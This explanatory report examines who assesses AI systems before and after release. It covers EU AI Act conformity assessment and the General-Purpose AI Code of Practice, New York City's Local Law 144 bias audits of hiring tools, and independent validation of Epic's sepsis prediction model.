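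A system that compares faces in a railway station with a watchlist belongs to the biometrics area. Until suitable standards exist, its provider needs a notified body to assess it. If the buyer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body, so the provider cannot choose a lenient one. Once suitable standards exist, a provider that applies them in full may assess the system itself.

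There is a reasonable argument for letting providers assess themselves when they apply a detailed standard. The standard gives them something definite to check against and leaves less to the developers' judgement. IEC 61508 similarly accepts a less independent assessor at its middle levels when the design is familiar. But publishing a standard does not make a false match less harmful. The provider also decides whether it has applied the whole standard, which is one of the things an outside assessor would check.

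Whether a medical device needs outside assessment depends on its risk class under the EU's medical device law. Manufacturers of most devices in the lowest class certify their own products. A program that looks for strokes in brain scans belongs in a higher class because a missed stroke could cause death or permanent disability, so a notified body must assess it. Because device law requires this outside assessment, the program is also high-risk under the AI Act.

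The notified body can see far more than a reviewer of the hiring tool would. It has access to the training and testing data where its task requires it, and it must run its own tests if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can also ask for the trained model and its parameters. Patient data may still be hard to use. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from Team-NB, the association of medical device certifiers, says that notified bodies need access that complies with privacy law, and sometimes independent datasets for further tests. Team-NB did not expect the EU's planned system for sharing health data to be fully available in time.

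### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

No notified body assesses a general-purpose model such as the one behind a popular chatbot. The Act instead gives extra duties to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk, and the Commission can designate others. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The article does not require any of the testing to be done by an outsider.

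The requirement for an outside reviewer appears only in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance with the Act by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. The safety and security chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. The signatory must give them enough time, information and access to do the work.

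Signatories can do without external evaluators in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. To claim this, the company must find no materially different ways in which the model could cause the harm in question, and must know of no difference in design or safeguards likely to raise the risk. The model must also score no higher than the earlier one on simple capability tests. A small, cheap version of an existing model could reasonably qualify. But the company makes this comparison itself, so it can skip external evaluation without an external evaluator having checked the comparison.

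The Code also excuses a company from independent evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a lot because qualified evaluators are scarce. Under IEC 61508, novelty is a reason to require a more independent assessor, but the shortage of experts that often comes with novelty can excuse a company from having one under the Code.

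These exceptions are easier to defend because the company must explain them. Before release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report includes any external evaluations or the reasons there were none. The AI Office can then ask who answered the public call and why the company turned them down. But the company still chooses and pays the evaluators it uses, and no authority has to approve the model before release.

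### After release

The Act relies heavily on providers at this stage too. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it. The provider of the hiring tool could ask employers how many women and men the tool recommended, and compare those figures with its test results. The Act originally called for a compulsory template for monitoring plans, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and an optional template, due by 2 September 2027. The change lets providers fit their plans to their products, but will probably make the plans harder for authorities to compare.

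Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the national authority. They have 10 days to report a death, two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report most other serious incidents, including serious damage to health, property or the environment and violations of fundamental rights. For medical devices, device law already governs reports of physical harm, so the AI Act requires reports only of rights violations.

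Incident reports work much better for some harms than for others. A hospital will probably notice when a patient dies after a missed diagnosis. If a biased hiring tool ranks a woman's application 200th, she may never learn that the tool existed, and each employer sees only its own applicants. The tool's provider is best placed to see the pattern across employers, but it would have to look for discrimination in its own product and then report itself.

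A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider described in advance do not require a new assessment. The notified body decides whether a change to a certified biometric system requires reassessment, but the provider of the hiring tool makes that decision itself and may be tempted to play down a large change, as Boeing did with MCAS.

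National authorities can correct a provider's self-assessment. They can demand its documentation and data, ask for source code if other checks are not enough, overrule a provider that has wrongly classified its system as low-risk, and order a dangerous system off the market. The Omnibus gave the AI Office similar powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and over systems in very large online platforms. AI Office officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and bring in independent auditors. These powers give the state better access than most hired reviewers get, but officials have to choose to exercise them, usually after the system is in use.

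The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit can also call on the Commission's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

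By November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents: how many there were, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also described an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Asking the companies is a sensible first step after an incident, but the Commission will need to test some of their answers itself.

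### The Digital Omnibus and the missing certifiers

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the rules for Annex III systems would have applied. The table shows the main dates.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
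| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Systems put on the market before the high-risk rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could run for years without a conformity assessment, while an identical tool launched a month later would need one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

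The legislators attributed the delay to late standards and late national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act, counted nine member states that had designated both an authority to supervise the market and an authority to approve notified bodies by 17 June 2026. A certifier cannot be designated as a notified body in a country that lacks the second authority.

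This is also why the AI Act probably had few notified bodies, if any, at the end of 2026. After legislators agreed on the Omnibus in May, Team-NB expected that the designation procedures might begin in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess all the medical devices that need assessment. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies, so outsiders will be able to follow the number.

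Medical device law is the nearest guide to how many notified bodies the AI Act could have. There were 51 for medical devices in October 2025, according to BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from the German device industry. But only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members were interested in a designation under the AI Act, according to a speaker cited in RAPS's *Euro Convergence*, a report on a 2025 conference. If the others stay out, many manufacturers will have to move their AI products, or all their business, to a new certifier.

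The Omnibus offers a partial solution by allowing certifiers already designated under product law to assess the AI requirements too, if their national authority has checked their independence and competence for this work. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, and can use a single application where product law allows it. This avoids some duplicate paperwork but does not increase the number of people who can test neural networks.

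The Omnibus also changed what assessors of AI products must examine. Under the original Act, some products could pass without anyone assessing the provider's quality management system. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have added that assessment but removed the notified body's powers to examine data and test the AI. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) warned that an assessor could then approve a company's procedures without examining the system itself. The certifier BSI (2026) asked legislators to restore the powers over data. The final text includes the quality system assessment, the powers to examine data and test the AI, and continued surveillance of the quality system. BSI sells such assessments and so gains from broader ones, but Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body and don't sell assessments, reached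 a similar conclusion.

Legislators moved machinery to a list of products, including cars and aircraft, to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Any AI requirements for these products have to come through the laws that govern them.

### Why legislators limited outside assessment

Recital 125, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, explains why providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. Professional certifiers have experience in product safety, but a credit-scoring system, for example, poses different kinds of risk. The legislators therefore limited outside assessment, at least at first, to biometric and product-related systems.

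The argument has some merit. A certifier that has spent 30 years testing pacemakers may have little idea how to tell whether an exam-marking system is unfair to children who speak another language at home. If it approved the system after an incompetent review, schools might trust the system more than they would have on the provider's word alone.

Industry also points to a shortage of reviewers. At the 2025 conference, an AI specialist from BSI said that data scientists and machine learning experts were scarce and very expensive, and that certifiers had to compete with other companies for them. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage of reviewers could hinder the Act. BVMed asked for at least 24 more months to prepare medical devices and got 12. If the Act also required notified bodies to assess every tool for hiring, lending and education, the providers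 of those tools would join a queue that already threatens to delay medical devices. A year's wait for an assessor also harms patients who could have benefited from a good diagnostic tool.

The fee itself is a weaker objection. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost the provider €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, roughly 2% to 4% of the system's value. That estimate may be too low for a complex system, especially if specialists' wages keep rising. But even a fee several times higher would be modest for a hiring tool that affects hundreds of thousands of applicants. Small companies have a stronger complaint, because they may have to recover the fee from their first ten customers, while a large rival can spread it across thousands.

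The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, recommended compulsory third-party assessment for every high-risk system, according to *Conformity Assessment and Self-Assessment*, a commentary on the 2021 draft. Jacobs and colleagues cite other scholars who distrust notified bodies because they are private firms under contract to the providers they assess. Sending more systems to notified bodies would satisfy the committee but would not address these scholars' objection, which better supports using public assessors or changing how private ones are paid.

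The strongest reply to Recital 125 is that certifiers will not gain experience of hiring or credit systems if no law requires outside assessment of these systems. Lack of experience is therefore a good reason to begin slowly, for example with a few uses or with large providers, but a much weaker reason to exempt seven of the eight Annex III areas from outside assessment without setting a date to review that choice.

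### The size of the harm or the category of product

The four examples show what determines the reviewer.

| System | Reviewer before release | What determines this |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | The provider | Its area in Annex III |
| Face identification | A notified body or public authority; the provider alone once it fully applies standards | Its area, and the state of the standards |
| Medical device that detects strokes | A notified body | Its class under device law |
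| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The provider, plus external evaluators if it signed the Code and no exception applies | Training computation or designation, then a voluntary code |

Under the Act, how independent an assessor must be depends mostly on the system's category. The category often reflects the potential harm, since medical device law places a program that could let a patient die in a higher class than one that tracks sleep. Legislators also singled out biometrics because they considered it especially sensitive. But Article 43 has no general rule requiring a more independent assessor for a system that could do more damage.

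The gap is clearest in critical infrastructure. An AI safety component in a city's water supply is high-risk under Annex III, yet its provider may assess it alone. A safety component in a lift can require assessment by a notified body, although a failure would endanger only the people in the lift. If engineers applied IEC 61508 to the water system and found that a failure could kill very many people, an independent organisation would have to assess the hazard analysis.

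Jacobs and colleagues find the same problem within product law. The AI Act treats a product's AI as high-risk only if product law already requires outside assessment. Most of those laws predate the Act, and their assessment requirements do not depend on whether AI makes the product more dangerous. A product judged safe enough for self-certification with simple controls can still be self-certified when a neural network replaces them. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 is a partial exception, because it requires outside assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning that changes its own behaviour.

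The rules for custom-made medical devices leave a more serious gap. Device law exempts most of these devices from outside assessment, even in classes where a mass-produced device would need it, because other rules are supposed to keep them safe. Because of this exemption, an AI system in an exempt device is not high-risk under the AI Act, so its provider does not even have to do a self-assessment against the Act's requirements. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom software whose advice could lead to a patient's death. They call for the gap to be closed urgently, and they have a good case, because AI is likely to make treatment tailored to one patient more common.

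The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closest to being based on the size of the potential harm. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but it identifies the models that could affect the most people, and the Act gives their providers the heaviest duties. Yet outside review of these models has a weaker legal basis than lift inspection, because it depends on a voluntary code with exceptions. The EU compensates by giving the Commission strong powers after a model is released. That is defensible if the Commission can act before much harm is done, but it poorly suits a model that someone could download and misuse on the day of its release.

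The Commission can narrow this gap without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it extend outside assessment to any of the seven other Annex III areas, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It could begin with critical infrastructure, where the possible harm is large and certifiers' experience of physical safety is most useful. To judge how well internal control works elsewhere, it would need to know how often providers' own assessments are wrong. Incident reports will reveal only some errors, so national authorities would have to retest a random sample of self-assessed systems.

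## New York City's required bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using a covered tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The EU AI Act, by contrast, allows a company that sells a hiring tool to assess the tool itself. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

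### Which tools the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give people a score, ranking, label or recommendation. It applies only to people who have applied for a job linked to an office in the city. An employer may therefore use an unaudited tool to search a database of CVs for people to invite to apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

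The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules published with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

Employers can easily avoid the second of these conditions. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by combining a tool's score, a recruiter's rating and years of experience. The employer needs an audit if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if the score counts for 33%, the rating for 34% and experience for 33%, although the tool is the same and the ranking will probably be similar. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, notes that the law does not apply as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. Applicants cannot see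 the weights, so they cannot check whether an audit was required.

### The audit, the summary and the notice

The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The calculations normally use records of how the tool has treated real applicants. A first-time user may rely on other employers' records, and an auditor with too few records may use test data instead. Later audits take place yearly and serve as post-deployment monitoring, but the rules do not require a new audit when the vendor changes the tool.

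The employer must post a summary on its website with the results for each group, the source of the data and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the law does not require the employer to provide one.

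The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unaudited use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement, and they disqualify anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not have an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or hold a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either.

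This gives the auditor some technical and managerial independence, but the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says a vendor may have an independent auditor examine its tool, so the fee evidently does not count as a financial interest. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The ban on employment ties applies only during the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the vendor a month later.

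The rules also don't guarantee the auditor access to the algorithm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that they don't specify how the auditor gets access, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. In one of the city's own examples, the vendor gathers the data from employers and gives it to the auditor.

### How the impact ratio works

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

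impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, so women advance at three-quarters the rate of men.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large gap if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 52% of 1,000 men and 48% of 1,000 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews the top 100 people, and 70 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 3% ÷ 7%, or 0.43. The employer could truthfully publish the 0.92 without ever calculating the ratio for interviews.

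### Why there is no pass mark

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum. In the city's worked example of a tool that scores "culture fit", the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, and the law would still allow an employer to publish that result and keep using the tool.

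The department answers that other federal, state and city laws already prohibit discrimination, and it refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A single ratio is also a weak statistical basis for banning a tool, because one more selection can change it substantially when a group is small. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool measures something the job requires. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes this as the central question in federal civil rights law.

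The law relies instead on publicity, which could lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools and give employers a reason to buy fairer ones. But a published ratio of 0.75 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence, while an employer that hides it risks only a modest fine. Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, says the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices that disadvantage a group without good reason. If federal agencies stop enforcing that protection, employers will have less to fear from publishing a low ratio, but also less reason to improve the tool.

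### 391 employers and 18 audits

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the students' findings, Wright and colleagues counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

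An employer with no posted audit might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which, so these figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, but the law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's decision that it is not covered.

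Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, if not most, fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If employers mainly publish good results, the public audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

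In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger set of audits, the 116 they could find up to early November 2024, from 44 reports by 11 auditors. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them. This less favorable result is compatible with the earlier finding, since a single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count.

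### Missing applicants and invented scores

In 83% of these audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Several audits lacked this information for a large majority of applicants. The city forbids auditors from guessing it, for example from people's names.

Missing data can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 360 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.90. If the tool also rejected 250 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the selection rate for women would be 360 ÷ 1,250, or 28.8%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues made similar worst-case calculations for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones. The lower figure is more realistic, but it still leaves many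 favourable results in doubt.

The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed also described serious difficulty getting the data they needed. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) named data requirements and data reliability among the problems their audit firm, Eticas, faced when building software for these audits.

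Gerchick and colleagues found audits based on scores from a random number generator, which don't show how the tool treats real people. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published case of it failing one. Employers may also pool their data with others that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

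### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The review covered July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

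The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the quality of the audit or the auditor's independence. The department did not use its own formal procedure for these checks or consult the city's technology office. It also took the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its checks missed any employer that used a covered tool but published no audit.

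The department's then commissioner defended the department to the City Council, saying it was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The first two points are fair. The third is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants cannot complain about a tool they don't know about, and the hotline was losing most of the test complaints.

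Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, seek technical advice and monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. But it declined to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, or to create a process for finding others without waiting for a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which is one of the busiest auditors under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.

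### More capacity in 2026

The department has since gained staff, money and a research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early focus, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The extra staff and money could remove the department's main excuse for relying on complaints, but even with more inspectors, it will still struggle to identify employers that have decided the law doesn't cover them.

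The council also passed the City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. State legislators have proposed bills that would also cover tools that only assist human managers and would let applicants sue employers, vendors and developers.

### When a better auditor makes little difference

A hypothetical example shows how much the law's scope matters. Suppose 100 employers each use a seriously biased tool, but only 20 decide that the law covers them and hire an auditor. The auditors detect the bias in 12 cases (60%), and half of those employers publish the result, so the public learns of six biased tools. More independent auditors who detected 90% would raise that to nine. If the city instead made 80 of the employers hire the original auditors, the public would learn of 24.

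An independent auditor adds little when the law's scope is narrow, the employer decides whether it needs an audit, and nobody checks that decision. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and have the agency publish all audits in one place. Together, these changes would make a missing audit much easier to detect. However, broadening the law's scope would remove a reason employers now have to rely less on automated scores.

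Defenders of the law can reply that any first attempt will have flaws. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the nation, and the law produced a first set of public audits for others to study. Gerchick and colleagues could measure the missing data largely because auditors had to report how many applicants they left out. Wright and colleagues credit the law with making some employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer said it had chosen not to use such tools for jobs in the city.

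These are real benefits, and the EU's self-assessment of hiring tools will not give the public comparable figures. But so far, researchers have benefited more than applicants. The trained students often could not find an audit or notice within half an hour, and none of the reports they found explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

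## The Epic sepsis model and independent testing after deployment

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and it is hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most. More than half of US hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers published a large test of it in 2021. No rule required such a test, and because the model came with software the hospitals already had, they could adopt it without assessing a new supplier.

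Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan, an Epic customer, studied how the model had performed at the university's hospital. This would usually be classed as only second-party review, but the researchers chose their own methods and did not answer to Epic.

### What the alerts caught and missed

The team looked back at 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. Scaled down to 1,000 stays and rounded, the results were:

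| Per 1,000 stays | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 22 | 44 |
| Patient did not | 159 | 774 |

The model flagged 22 of the 66 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the 181 patients with alerts, 22 (12%) had sepsis. Staff who examined each patient only at the first alert would have had to see eight patients to find one case. If they reassessed patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation. Only about 5 of the 22 patients correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly.

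The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the model's scores rank patients, regardless of which score triggers an alert. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

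### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. The company told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that each health system has to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

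The point about thresholds is weak. A score of 6 was within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than two-thirds of cases, and it would not have changed the AUC.

The 183 patients are a better argument. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 38 for each of those patients. If a nurse can check a patient in five minutes, finding one overlooked case of a disease that often kills takes about three hours, which many would consider worthwhile. But this estimate holds only if the nurse, after about 33 false alarms, still checks the 38th patient as carefully as the first.

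### Warnings that came after the doctors had acted

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and varied which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
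| Only those before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection and ordered them. An alert triggered this way is correct but useless to the doctor. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis, so the model's alerts could often have been based on what staff already knew.

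Accuracy fell partly because the model has less data early in a patient's stay. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's model fell further, to no better than chance.

A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use and published on its benefits for patients. One before-and-after study found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% once staff received the alerts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider that result prone to bias. The before-and-after study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff who look harder for sepsis find more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's care improves. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite,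 found that patients did not get antibiotics any sooner. The first version may still have helped some hospitals, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that it predicted poorly.

### Why Epic's own tests missed the problem

Epic had tested the model before release on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, but these patients differed from those at other hospitals. A later study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where patients had more sepsis, cancer and other illnesses, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 encounters and found an average AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between sites reflected real differences rather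 than chance.

Epic also defined sepsis differently. It relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Singh objected that this trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although they miss some cases. Because the model's inputs also included antibiotics, it could do well in testing by flagging patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis, which was of little use on the ward.

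Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. If Epic had hired an outside firm to repeat its tests on the same data with the same definition, the firm would probably have confirmed Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found the problem because it tested the model on its own patients, using its own definition.

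### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of the model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Its developers used Sepsis-3, a research definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. Wong, Currey and colleagues (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had all tuned it to local data. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, so its results and those of the independent testers now roughly agree.

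False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The results also depend on what counts as a prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the general version, without local tuning, at three hospitals around Boston. The model's AUC was 0.86 by the usual method, which uses each patient's highest score. When the researchers checked every hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The usual method ignores false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off earlier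 in the stay. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, though local tuning would probably improve it. Wong and colleagues got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored individual predictions over the next 12 hours.

In August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released the better version, more than 100 organisations still used the original. Independent testing had exposed the flaw and probably helped get it fixed, but nobody was responsible for making sure hospitals replaced the original model.

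### How a hospital can monitor the model

A hospital can begin with a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients but staff do not see the results. Dutta and colleagues did this at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, from March to August 2024. They retrained the second version on about 250,000 earlier encounters and compared its scores with the outcomes of 198,494 later ones, including emergency visits that did not lead to admission. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, the model would have flagged 212 of every 1,000 encounters and caught 24 of the 29 that involved sepsis. Before turning the alerts on, managers could decide whether they had enough nurses to respond to that many.

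Whoever runs the trial must also choose a definition of sepsis. Among the same patients, 2.9% had sepsis under Sepsis-3 but 1.2% under the definition based on Medicare's quality rules, and the AUC was 0.89 for the first and 0.94 for the second. Even a sound definition can make warnings look earlier than they are. The median warning came 3.4 hours before onset under Sepsis-3. But in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said they would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

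The hospital should test the alerts as staff will receive them. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example during the eight hours after the first. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a later alert that mattered. Silencing may still be worthwhile because staff cannot respond to every alert, but the hospital should measure how often it suppresses important ones.

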